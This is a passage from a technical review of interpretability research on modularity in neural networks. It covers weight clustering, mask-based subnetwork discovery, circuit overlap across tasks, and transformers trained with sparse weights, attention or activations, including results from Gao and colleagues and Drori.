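Both of those studies covered only image networks. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for clusters in language models using only their weights. Wang applied Elhage and colleagues' composition score to every pair of components in which one can write to the residual stream and the other can later read from it. Earlier researchers had found this score too noisy to use on whole heads. Wang compared each squared score with 1/d, the exact average for two randomly oriented components in a stream of d dimensions. In the models tested, 70–89% of head pairs were far from this chance level, with some strongly coupled and others overlapping less than chance would predict.

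One of the resulting clusters in GPT-2 small contained all five known induction heads and two of the three mover heads from the "Mary and John" circuit. Deleting it removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. This shows that the weights alone can reveal heads that work together, even when the method doesn't look for a particular behaviour. The deletion is weaker evidence that the cluster's boundary is right, because removing the induction heads should stop most copying whatever else the cluster contains. The map shows which connections the weights allow, but doesn't measure how much the model uses them on real text.

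### Finding functions with weight masks

Another approach starts from a function and looks for the weights that perform it. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) freezes a trained network and learns a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. Training the mask on one function, with a penalty for every weight it keeps, leaves a subnetwork for that function. Inverting the mask deletes the subnetwork and keeps everything else. The paper masks weights rather than neurons because two functions can pass through the same neuron and still use different weights.

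One study tested neural networks for two properties, specialisation and reuse. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses a module if it applies the same weights whenever it needs the same function. In a network trained to add and multiply, the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, which is some evidence of specialisation.

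In the test of reuse, networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d. They learned two adders, although one would have been enough. In a recurrent network, deleting the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. In a plain feedforward network, the same deletion left accuracy at 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second. Weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operation was the same.

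Csordás and colleagues also trained a transformer and a recurrent network on every type of command in a task that translated phrases such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They then learned a mask over the weights using examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The remaining subnetwork did badly on combinations such as "jump twice", although it could still combine other verbs with "twice". The full networks must therefore have combined "jump" with other words using extra weights that a general rule would not have needed.

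*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used similar masks and reached a more positive conclusion. Its image networks had to find the odd one out among four images, three of which followed a compound rule, such as one shape being inside another and touching it. If a network checks "inside" and "touching" separately, deleting the weights for one check should leave the other intact. This was often the case, both in image networks and in a four-layer version of BERT that judged whether subjects and verbs agreed. Some results were mixed. In one image network, the check for contact occupied a small separate subnetwork, but the check for the number of shapes was spread out. Pre-trained language models separated their checks more reliably than those trained from scratch, while pre-training made no clear difference for image networks.

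The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lepori and colleagues asked whether a network separates two parts of one task, which is close to what Csordás and colleagues call specialisation, and both found evidence of it. Csordás and colleagues' negative result concerns reuse across contexts, which Lepori and colleagues didn't test. Lepori and colleagues also point out that nobody had searched the command networks for a general "repeat" operation. A network could well separate its functions yet contain several copies of each, and someone interpreting it would have to find and explain every copy.

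Like pruning, a learned mask can create an ability that the network lacked, so Lepori and colleagues repeated their search on untrained networks. In three of their settings, including shape counting, the results for trained and untrained networks were no different. They also had to choose which functions to look for in advance, so the method can't discover a division of labour that nobody has thought of.

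### Experts in pre-trained transformers

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested two language models for specialisation. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to one of 16 experts in some of its layers. T5 has ordinary MLPs, so they divided the neurons in each MLP into 16 groups without changing the model. They scored every neuron on 576 narrow functions, such as telling two senses of a word apart, recognising true statements about one kind of fact or classifying the sentiment of a review. For each function, they took the top-scoring 1% of neurons in a layer and checked whether some experts or groups contained more of them than chance would predict.

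| Kind of function | T5 groups | T5, random groups | Switch experts | Switch, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 33.8% | 25.2% | 35.4% | 22.6% |
| Facts | 21.4% | 6.1% | 26.0% | 5.2% |
| Language tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% | 21.9% | 0.3% |

The figures are the shares of experts that specialise in each kind of function. Much of the apparent specialisation in word senses also appears in random groups of neurons, so it doesn't require special grouping. A few neurons that perform well on many senses can produce it. The evidence for modules is much stronger for language tasks.

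In T5's last four layers, adding noise to the 10% of neuron groups that were best at a set of language tasks reduced accuracy by nearly 30%, to chance level. Above about 6% of neurons, disturbing whole groups did more harm than disturbing the same number of the best individual neurons. The researchers infer that the neurons in a group depend on each other. Specialised experts mattered much less in the Switch Transformer. Blocking them and then fine-tuning the model lowered its average score only from 73.23 to 72.78, so the other experts could largely replace them.

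The roles of neuron groups stabilized after about 15% of training, and those of individual neurons after about 75%. Some neurons had more than one role and worked well for both facts and language tasks.

Current mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B have many more experts per layer, so these results may not carry over. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) measures the structure of such models by linking experts that are often active together, keeping the strongest 10% of the links in each layer and computing Q. This can reveal groups of experts that are used together, but experts in the same group may have quite different functions. Discarding weak links can also raise Q by itself, so Q needs to be compared with that of a randomised control whose weak links are discarded in the same way.

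### Circuits that share their components

Circuits for unrelated tasks overlap heavily, at least when the units are whole heads and MLPs, which suggests that language models don't have a separate module for each task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the "Mary and John" task with questions about the colours of objects in a larger version of GPT-2, and found that the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that in Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of the tasks it studied, most of which involve rating text, shared about half or more of their components. The overlap was mainly in the middle and later layers, unlike the early-layer core that Kervadec and colleagues found.

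*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether such circuits are specific to their tasks. It covered six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the top 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They did the same with single MLP neurons.

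Circuits of whole components were consistent across examples of the same task. In the median case, 89% of the components selected for one example belonged to the task's circuit. But deleting a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit. On average, 56% of the components in either of two circuits appeared in both, compared with about 5% for two random selections of a tenth of a model's components.

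The pattern reversed for neurons, where deleting a task's own neurons did far more damage to that task than deleting another task's. However, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example belonged to the task's circuit. Whole components are too coarse to separate the tasks, and the selected neurons vary too much between examples to describe a task as a whole.

These numbers depend heavily on the scoring method. Circuits found for the same task with two different scoring methods overlapped by only 23%, whereas circuits found for different tasks with the same method overlapped by 56%. The second method also gave a larger specificity gap, of 5.4 points. Part of the shared core may therefore consist of components that the scoring method tends to score highly whatever the task. In two Gemma models, the first method produced circuits made almost entirely of MLPs. An MLP has thousands of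 neurons, so two tasks could use the same MLP without sharing any neurons.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures the overlap between two circuits in two ways. The first is the share of edges they have in common. The second is whether the model can still do task A when only the edges in task B's circuit carry their normal values and all other edges carry values from an altered prompt. If it can, the circuits overlap in function, even if they share few edges.

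### Skills that are not in one place

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried to extract a single skill from a general network. If the skill had its own neurons, they could keep those neurons and delete the rest.

The researchers first trained small networks on two unrelated groups of puzzles. Each puzzle was to determine whether an odd or even number of certain input bits were on, and the hardest puzzle in each group combined three simpler ones. The researchers then pruned the neurons that mattered least for one group's hardest puzzle, removing as many as they could while a little retraining still restored that skill. Many of the pruned networks could also recover some ability on the other group's hardest puzzle, but others could not. The networks differed only in their random initialization, so the same task and training method don't always produce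 the same degree of separation.

A related experiment suggests why skills become entangled. In a version of the puzzle that combined four simpler ones, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined puzzle when they also trained on the simpler ones, while none of 40 learned it when trained on it alone. If complex skills grow out of simple ones, several complex skills may depend on the same simple one, and they then can't be cleanly separated.

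Michaud and colleagues then pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise in predicting Python code. Pruning made its predictions much worse, but further training on Python restored them. After a moderate amount of this training, the model performed equally well whether the researchers had deleted the neurons that seemed least important for Python or random ones. They found no sign of separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons.

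That doesn't prove that none exist, because their importance score only roughly estimated the effect of deleting a neuron, and retraining can rebuild what pruning destroyed. Predicting Python is also a very broad skill that involves English comments, arithmetic and general pattern matching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found specific neurons for much narrower tasks, so both results could be right. Different human languages may not have separate parts either, since Franco and colleagues found that models reuse some heads across languages.

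### Recurring patterns of links

A network without separate modules could still be built from repeated patterns. Biologists call a small pattern of links a "motif" if it occurs more often in a network than in comparable random ones. In a feed-forward loop, for example, A affects C both directly and through B. The attribution graph for the "Dallas" prompt has this shape because of its shortcut to "Austin".

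*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Michael Kenney that counts motifs in attribution graphs. Motifs would make these graphs easier to read if the same pattern usually did the same job. The counts alone can't show that, because the shortcut in a feed-forward loop can reinforce the longer path in one graph and oppose it in another. The random graphs used for comparison would also need the same layers as the real ones. Links in an attribution graph only run forward, and cross-layer transcoders encourage shortcuts, so feed-forward loops could be common for reasons unrelated to the original model.

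### Reuse and narrow interfaces

Reusing components across tasks reduces the number of components but makes the tasks harder to separate. Suppose 100 tasks each use ten components. If none are shared, there are 1,000 components to explain. If five of the ten are the same for every task, there are 505. But this saves work only if each shared component does the same job in every task. If its job is different in each task, the five shared components have 500 jobs, and with the 500 unshared components there are again 1,000 things to explain.

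Evidence on which case is more common is limited. In Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the few attention heads in the shared core had general-purpose roles, which is the favourable case. But most of the core consisted of MLPs, whose roles are much harder to state. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) describes a direct test: keep the facts in a prompt the same, change only the task, and see whether a head responds to different facts or affects later components differently.

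A component shared by 100 tasks prevents a clean division even if it has one fixed job, because deleting or editing it affects all of them, and checking a change on one task is not enough. Scores such as n-cut and Q require a division in which every node belongs to exactly one group. If the groups correspond to tasks, a head that serves five tasks has to go in one group, and its links to the other four count against the division. A network built from a few well-defined, widely shared components could therefore score as less modular than one with separate copies for each task, even though it would be easier to explain.

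A narrow interface reduces the work of reading modules separately, as in the earlier example of modules that exchange one of two signals, but clusters don't guarantee a narrow interface. In the six-node graph, the single link between C and D could carry a yes or no, or a number whose exact value changes everything the second triangle does. The n-cut and Q are the same in both cases. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse modules partly because they find it hard to bring data from different places into a common format. A common format is one part of a good interface, so this may also be a reason to expect few narrow interfaces in networks trained in the usual way.

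Transformers do seem to have some narrow interfaces between components. Merullo and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that communicate through one or two directions, and Wang found a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that induction depends on. Deleting that subspace removed 82–96% of the induction ability of six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The two dimensions are therefore necessary, but induction heads may still need information from the rest of the stream, such as which token to copy. To show that two dimensions are enough, one would have to keep only those dimensions of what the heads receive from earlier components and check that the heads still find and copy the right token.

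## Models trained to be sparse or modular

Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting well, so it doesn't directly encourage few connections or narrow interfaces. Some researchers limit weights, attention or activity during training, or reward the model for forming modules, and then check whether the model's computation is easier to follow.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The best-known example is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because training still computes an update for it. The model therefore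 learns which connections to keep as it trains, whereas pruning removes connections from a model that was trained without any pressure to use few.

Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many dimensions or neurons, because that would take too many connections. Gao and colleagues also set a mild limit on activity, letting about one unit in four be active at a time, and added a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store common pairs.

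They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Their nodes are as small as the architecture allows. Each is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single dimension of the residual stream where a component reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight. They gave every node a trainable number, kept the nodes whose number was positive, and froze the rest at their average activation over the training data. They trained these numbers so that the model did well on the task with as few nodes as possible. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

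Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Freezing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, which makes the last position attend to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, which copies the type of mark to the last position. The sign of that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

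This explanation covers where the head attends and why, which a path expansion with fixed attention patterns leaves out. It is also almost readable without reference to the task, because the two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, and a person could inspect them all. The circuit uses 9 of these edges.

Other circuits were less tidy. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. The average represents the nesting depth, and a second head turns it into a yes or no. The channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

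The bracket circuit led to a testable prediction. If the model averages over the text, a very long list should dilute the signal, and the model should fail to detect that it is inside a nested list. The full sparse model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may also average over the text, though other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

Gao and colleagues hand-picked the circuits they studied because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Wu and colleagues found that these models use different circuits for differently worded prompts, which is a further reason not to treat the circuit for one task as part of a complete description of the model.

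### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because of hardware. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work, including multiplication by scattered nonzero weights. Training is also inefficient because many neurons stop activating altogether.

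For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. For comparison, GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable dense ones, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3 and use the resulting models for study.

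### Circuits that the full model does not use

In 2026, Drori repeated the experiment on three English tasks, using models trained on simple stories. In two tasks, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched a name, and in the third it had to choose between a question mark and a full stop. Drori counted nodes instead of edges. On the pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

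Drori then tested the pruning method on a task that no model would have learned: predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but 30 nodes is still very few for an ability the model doesn't have. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown that choosing what to delete from a random network can create an ability, and the same can evidently happen in a trained sparse network.

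Even circuits for real tasks sometimes worked differently from the full model they came from. One node was positive on men's names in the full model but negative on women's names after pruning. One attention head attended from the last word to the name in the full model. After pruning, it attended equally to every word and produced the right answer only because the nodes it copied from were nearly inactive on everything except names.

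The differences also affected new prompts. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", the next word should be "him". All the prompts used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the gender of the first name or by picking the opposite gender to the second. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required loss. On prompts with two men or two women, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, while many of the circuits gave it almost none because they used the second name.

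The normalisation steps make such results easier to produce. Deleting nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation scales up whatever is left. If the stream shrinks to a tenth of its length, a small push towards the right answer has ten times the effect. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger, although they didn't always generalise better.

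Drori set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their average values because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones. With averages, the pronoun task took about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages, so their circuits may be better than Drori's, but they trained their masks in much the same way. They acknowledge that their circuits would fail stricter tests, in which any node outside the circuit could take any value it has on ordinary text. Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether sparse training itself is useful.

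A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested testing circuits the way SPD and VPD test their parts, by deleting random or worst-case subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of always deleting all of them. A circuit could then no longer pass just because the effects of the deletions happen to cancel. To keep the worst-case search from exploiting noise, it would have to use the same deletions for a whole batch of prompts. With VPD, a test of this kind raised the number of parts needed for one prediction from 6 to 150. Nobody yet knows how sparse and dense models would compare under such a test.

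### Fewer weights without fewer nodes

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) deals with some of these problems. Zhang pruned vision transformers after ordinary training and then retrained them. To find circuits in these models, Zhang trained masks to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and limited how far normalisation could amplify the remaining nodes. Zhang compared circuits only when they matched their models equally well.

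Pruning made the weights more modular. Zhang measured how much lower the network's n-cut was than that of shuffled copies. This gap rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 with 70% of weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed. But the circuits for recognising single classes grew. The average circuit in the dense model contained about 11,100 nodes (15.0% of 74,160), and the average in four pruned models was 420 to 620 nodes larger. Retraining a dense model without pruning also enlarged the circuits, but by less.

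The pruned circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights. The whole network had shrunk by roughly the same factors, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights was no smaller. Without the limit on normalisation, the pruned circuits would also have appeared to have fewer nodes.

Unlike Gao and colleagues' models, Zhang's process images, keep at least a tenth of their weights, and became sparse only after training. Any of these differences could explain the different result. But the distinction between nodes and weights also matters for the sixteenfold figure, which is a count of edges. In a dense model, almost every node has an edge to every node it could feed in the next layer, so even a circuit with few nodes has many edges. The sparse models still mostly did better when Drori counted nodes, so the way of counting probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

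### Describing single weights

A weight in the circuit for one task may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether one short description could cover when a weight matters across the whole training distribution.

For each weight in a sample of nonzero MLP weights, they set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They showed those passages to a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote about 100 candidate descriptions as short computer programs. One such program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the program applied, and calculated

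recovery = 1 − (C₁ − C₀) / (C₂ − C₀)

where C₀ is the intact model's loss, C₁ is the loss with the weight restored only in the described places, and C₂ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it in the described places leaves the loss 0.0001 too high. The recovery is then 0.75, which is the lowest passing score. Restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 0.25, and the description may apply to at most half of all positions. These conditions rule out descriptions that succeed by being vague.

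| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference version of the work, reports higher pass rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, in line with the test on a single new sample. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the gap between sparse and dense models, because many descriptions of dense weights had passed by chance. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the stricter test.

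Some of the descriptions divide a neuron's function into finer parts. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and each of its nine input weights has its own description, with some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

A description of this kind covers when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Most descriptions refer only to the current token or its neighbours, so they can't express ideas such as "this refers to a person", and the method would fail on a weight that depends on one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Under the strict test, about 85% of the sampled nonzero weights in the better sparse model had no reliable description. A low rate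 for single weights doesn't show that a dense model is unreadable, since its meaningful units may be combinations of weights.

### Sparse attention in existing models

Retraining an existing model takes much less compute than training a new one. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to make only their attention sparse. They added a gate for each head and each pair of positions. The probability that a gate is open depends on how well the two positions' queries and keys match, and a shut gate stops that head from moving any information between them. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the loss at a chosen target. The pressure to shut gates keeps growing as long as the loss is below that target.

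GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges, the links through which a head carries information from one position to another. That is about five of the 2,080 edges possible for a head on a 64-token text. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The target losses were slightly higher than the original losses, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo, so perplexity rose by about 2% and 4%. OLMo's scores on standard tests stayed close to the original's. In another trial with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the sparse version found hidden facts as reliably as the dense one. The main OLMo run took two weeks on a single H100.

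The resulting circuits were smaller. To explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter in a copying task, Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. Across several tasks in GPT-2 and OLMo, sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. Some reduction in edges was inevitable, because the sparse GPT-2 kept only about one in 450 of its attention edges and the sparse OLMo about one in 230. The sparse circuits take up a larger share of their model's edges than the original circuits did, but they still leave a reader far fewer edges to follow.

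For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary GPT-2. Having fewer heads to trace makes the hardest part of an attribution graph easier to read, but the MLPs are as dense as before.

The extra training changed the circuits as well as trimming them. On two tasks, only about 40–50% of GPT-2's most important heads were the same before and after it. Single attention edges overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads matched at random. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they wanted the model to reorganise its computation. A circuit in the sparse model is therefore a poor guide to how the original model did the same task.

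### Sparse activity by design

A model can also have dense weights but few active neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active pass on their output at any token. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of a neuron from text that strongly activated it, then predicted where else the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%. A dense model with the same number of neurons reached 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from the limit on activity.

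The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach that loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and found that the loss roughly follows

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number that can be active. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 takes only about 2.3 times as many neurons to make up for it. The fit covers tiny models and simple text, so the exchange may be worse for larger ones.

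They also extracted circuits for single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95%, and the median circuit had 12. But the search chose neurons for their effect on one prediction and set all the others to zero, and Drori found a circuit for a nonsense task using the same kind of test. Removing the 11 neurons also left "eat" with about a fifth of its original probability, so other parts of the model also supported the prediction.

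The model may be more useful for testing other tools, because its true units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer and compared the vectors each learned with those the neurons write. The average best match had a cosine similarity of 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, where 1 would be perfect. This supports using transcoders in attribution graphs, but it also shows that a transcoder can miss part of the structure even when the number of features and the sparsity are set correctly.

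Keeping activity sparse with a wide dictionary of features at every layer takes a lot of memory in larger models. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing the dictionary by computing each feature's direction from the feature's number, written in binary. Each dimension of the residual stream has a chosen subset of the binary digits. The direction's entry in that dimension is positive if the subset contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. With well-chosen subsets, the directions are nearly at right angles, and in a stream with 2,048 dimensions no two have a dot product above about 0.045. Before each MLP, the model has to re-express its state using only a few of these features.

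Mack and colleagues estimate that training such a model with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an equally capable dense one, compared with 100 to 1,000 times for a model with sparse weights. Its features detected concepts at least as well as a sparse autoencoder's and were better for steering the model. These tests looked at single features, and sparse activity doesn't guarantee sparse connections between features.

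### Rewarding modules

Other training methods encourage modules directly. Reordering the neurons in a layer of an ordinary network doesn't change what the network computes, so nothing encourages related neurons to be near each other. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) gave each neuron a position in space, penalised long connections more than short ones, and swapped neurons during training whenever this shortened the connections. The aim was to make modules visible in a diagram of the weights, mostly in small fully connected networks.

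*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha et al., 2025) trained networks with a reward for dividing into clusters. The circuits for single image classes became smaller, but the clusters were no more specialised for particular classes than before. This is direct evidence that structural modularity can increase without functional modularity increasing.

A penalty on connections or activity may produce separate functions even when training doesn't reward clustering. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks, including a light transformer, on several tasks at once with sparsity penalties. Compact groups of units came to serve particular tasks, mainly in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed shared. The strength and form of the penalty affected how specialised the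 groups became, and giving a task more weight in training changed how the network allocated units to it. The number of modules therefore depends partly on training choices, not only on the tasks.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) uses a training loss that makes groups of neurons, or modules, compete for inputs. In a classifier trained this way, the choice of module carried information about the class, and the classifier stayed accurate when only the chosen modules ran. The paper does not claim that the whole network computes in modules, which would require connected chains of modules across layers, each chain with a recognisable function.

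*EMO* (2026) uses document boundaries to train modular mixture-of-experts models. During training, it averages the router's scores for each expert over all the tokens in a document and selects a pool of the highest-scoring experts. The router can then use only experts from that pool for the document's tokens, apart from a few shared experts that always run. If a layer had 128 experts and a pool of 32, someone studying one document could ignore the other 96. The constraint encourages experts that work on the same kind of text to form a group, but it doesn't encourage each expert to be simple internally.

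### From sparse models back to ordinary ones

All these models show that a network can predict text or classify images with a sparser or more divided computation, but such networks are larger, harder to train or less accurate. Ordinary models may compute the same outputs differently. For example, Draye and colleagues compared two small transformers that had both learned to add two-digit numbers. In the model with sparse attention, the first layer fetched the digits to add, and the second fetched the carry only when there was one. The model with ordinary attention spread information about each digit over all the positions, so a correct explanation of the sparse model would not apply to it.

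Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse models together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. A bridge before each attention layer and each MLP translates the dense model's state into the sparse model's, or the reverse. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards good predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other, so the two models' computations have to be compatible at each depth.

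Gao and colleagues tested two sparse models, each bridged to the same dense model. All three models had four layers. In one sparse model, they found a unit for the type of quotation mark, changed its value from "double" to "single", and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. In the other, a similar edit made the dense model more likely to predict a colon at the end of a line, though the effect was weaker. So the dense model contains directions that correspond to these units and affect its output in the expected way. This doesn't show that the dense model connects those directions by the same few edges as the sparse models do. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, but that could happen even if their mechanisms were quite different.

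Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate their sparse one. Each dense neuron came to mix about 150 of the sparse neurons. This mixing is expected under the superposition hypothesis, which holds that dense models are compressed versions of larger sparse ones. But because the sparse model came first, the experiment shows only that such compression is possible, not that ordinary training produces it.

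Fitting sparse parts to a finished model's own weights stays closer to the original model. Yan and colleagues found smaller circuits when they replaced one matrix with sparse factors. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, but the small errors in each matrix built up, so they had to retrain the nonzero values, with the pattern of zeros fixed, to recover the model's performance. The factors remained useful for finding circuits. However, the retraining optimised next-token prediction, not agreement with GPT-2's internal steps, so the retrained model's internal steps may have come to differ from GPT-2's.

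Bridges could support a stricter comparison. If a sparse model followed the dense model's steps, one could switch between them at any layer, any number of times, and the predictions would remain accurate. For L attention and MLP layers there are 2ᴸ such mixtures, and Gao and colleagues trained only on those with a single switch. Their four-layer models have eight attention and MLP layers, so it would be feasible to test all 256 mixtures.
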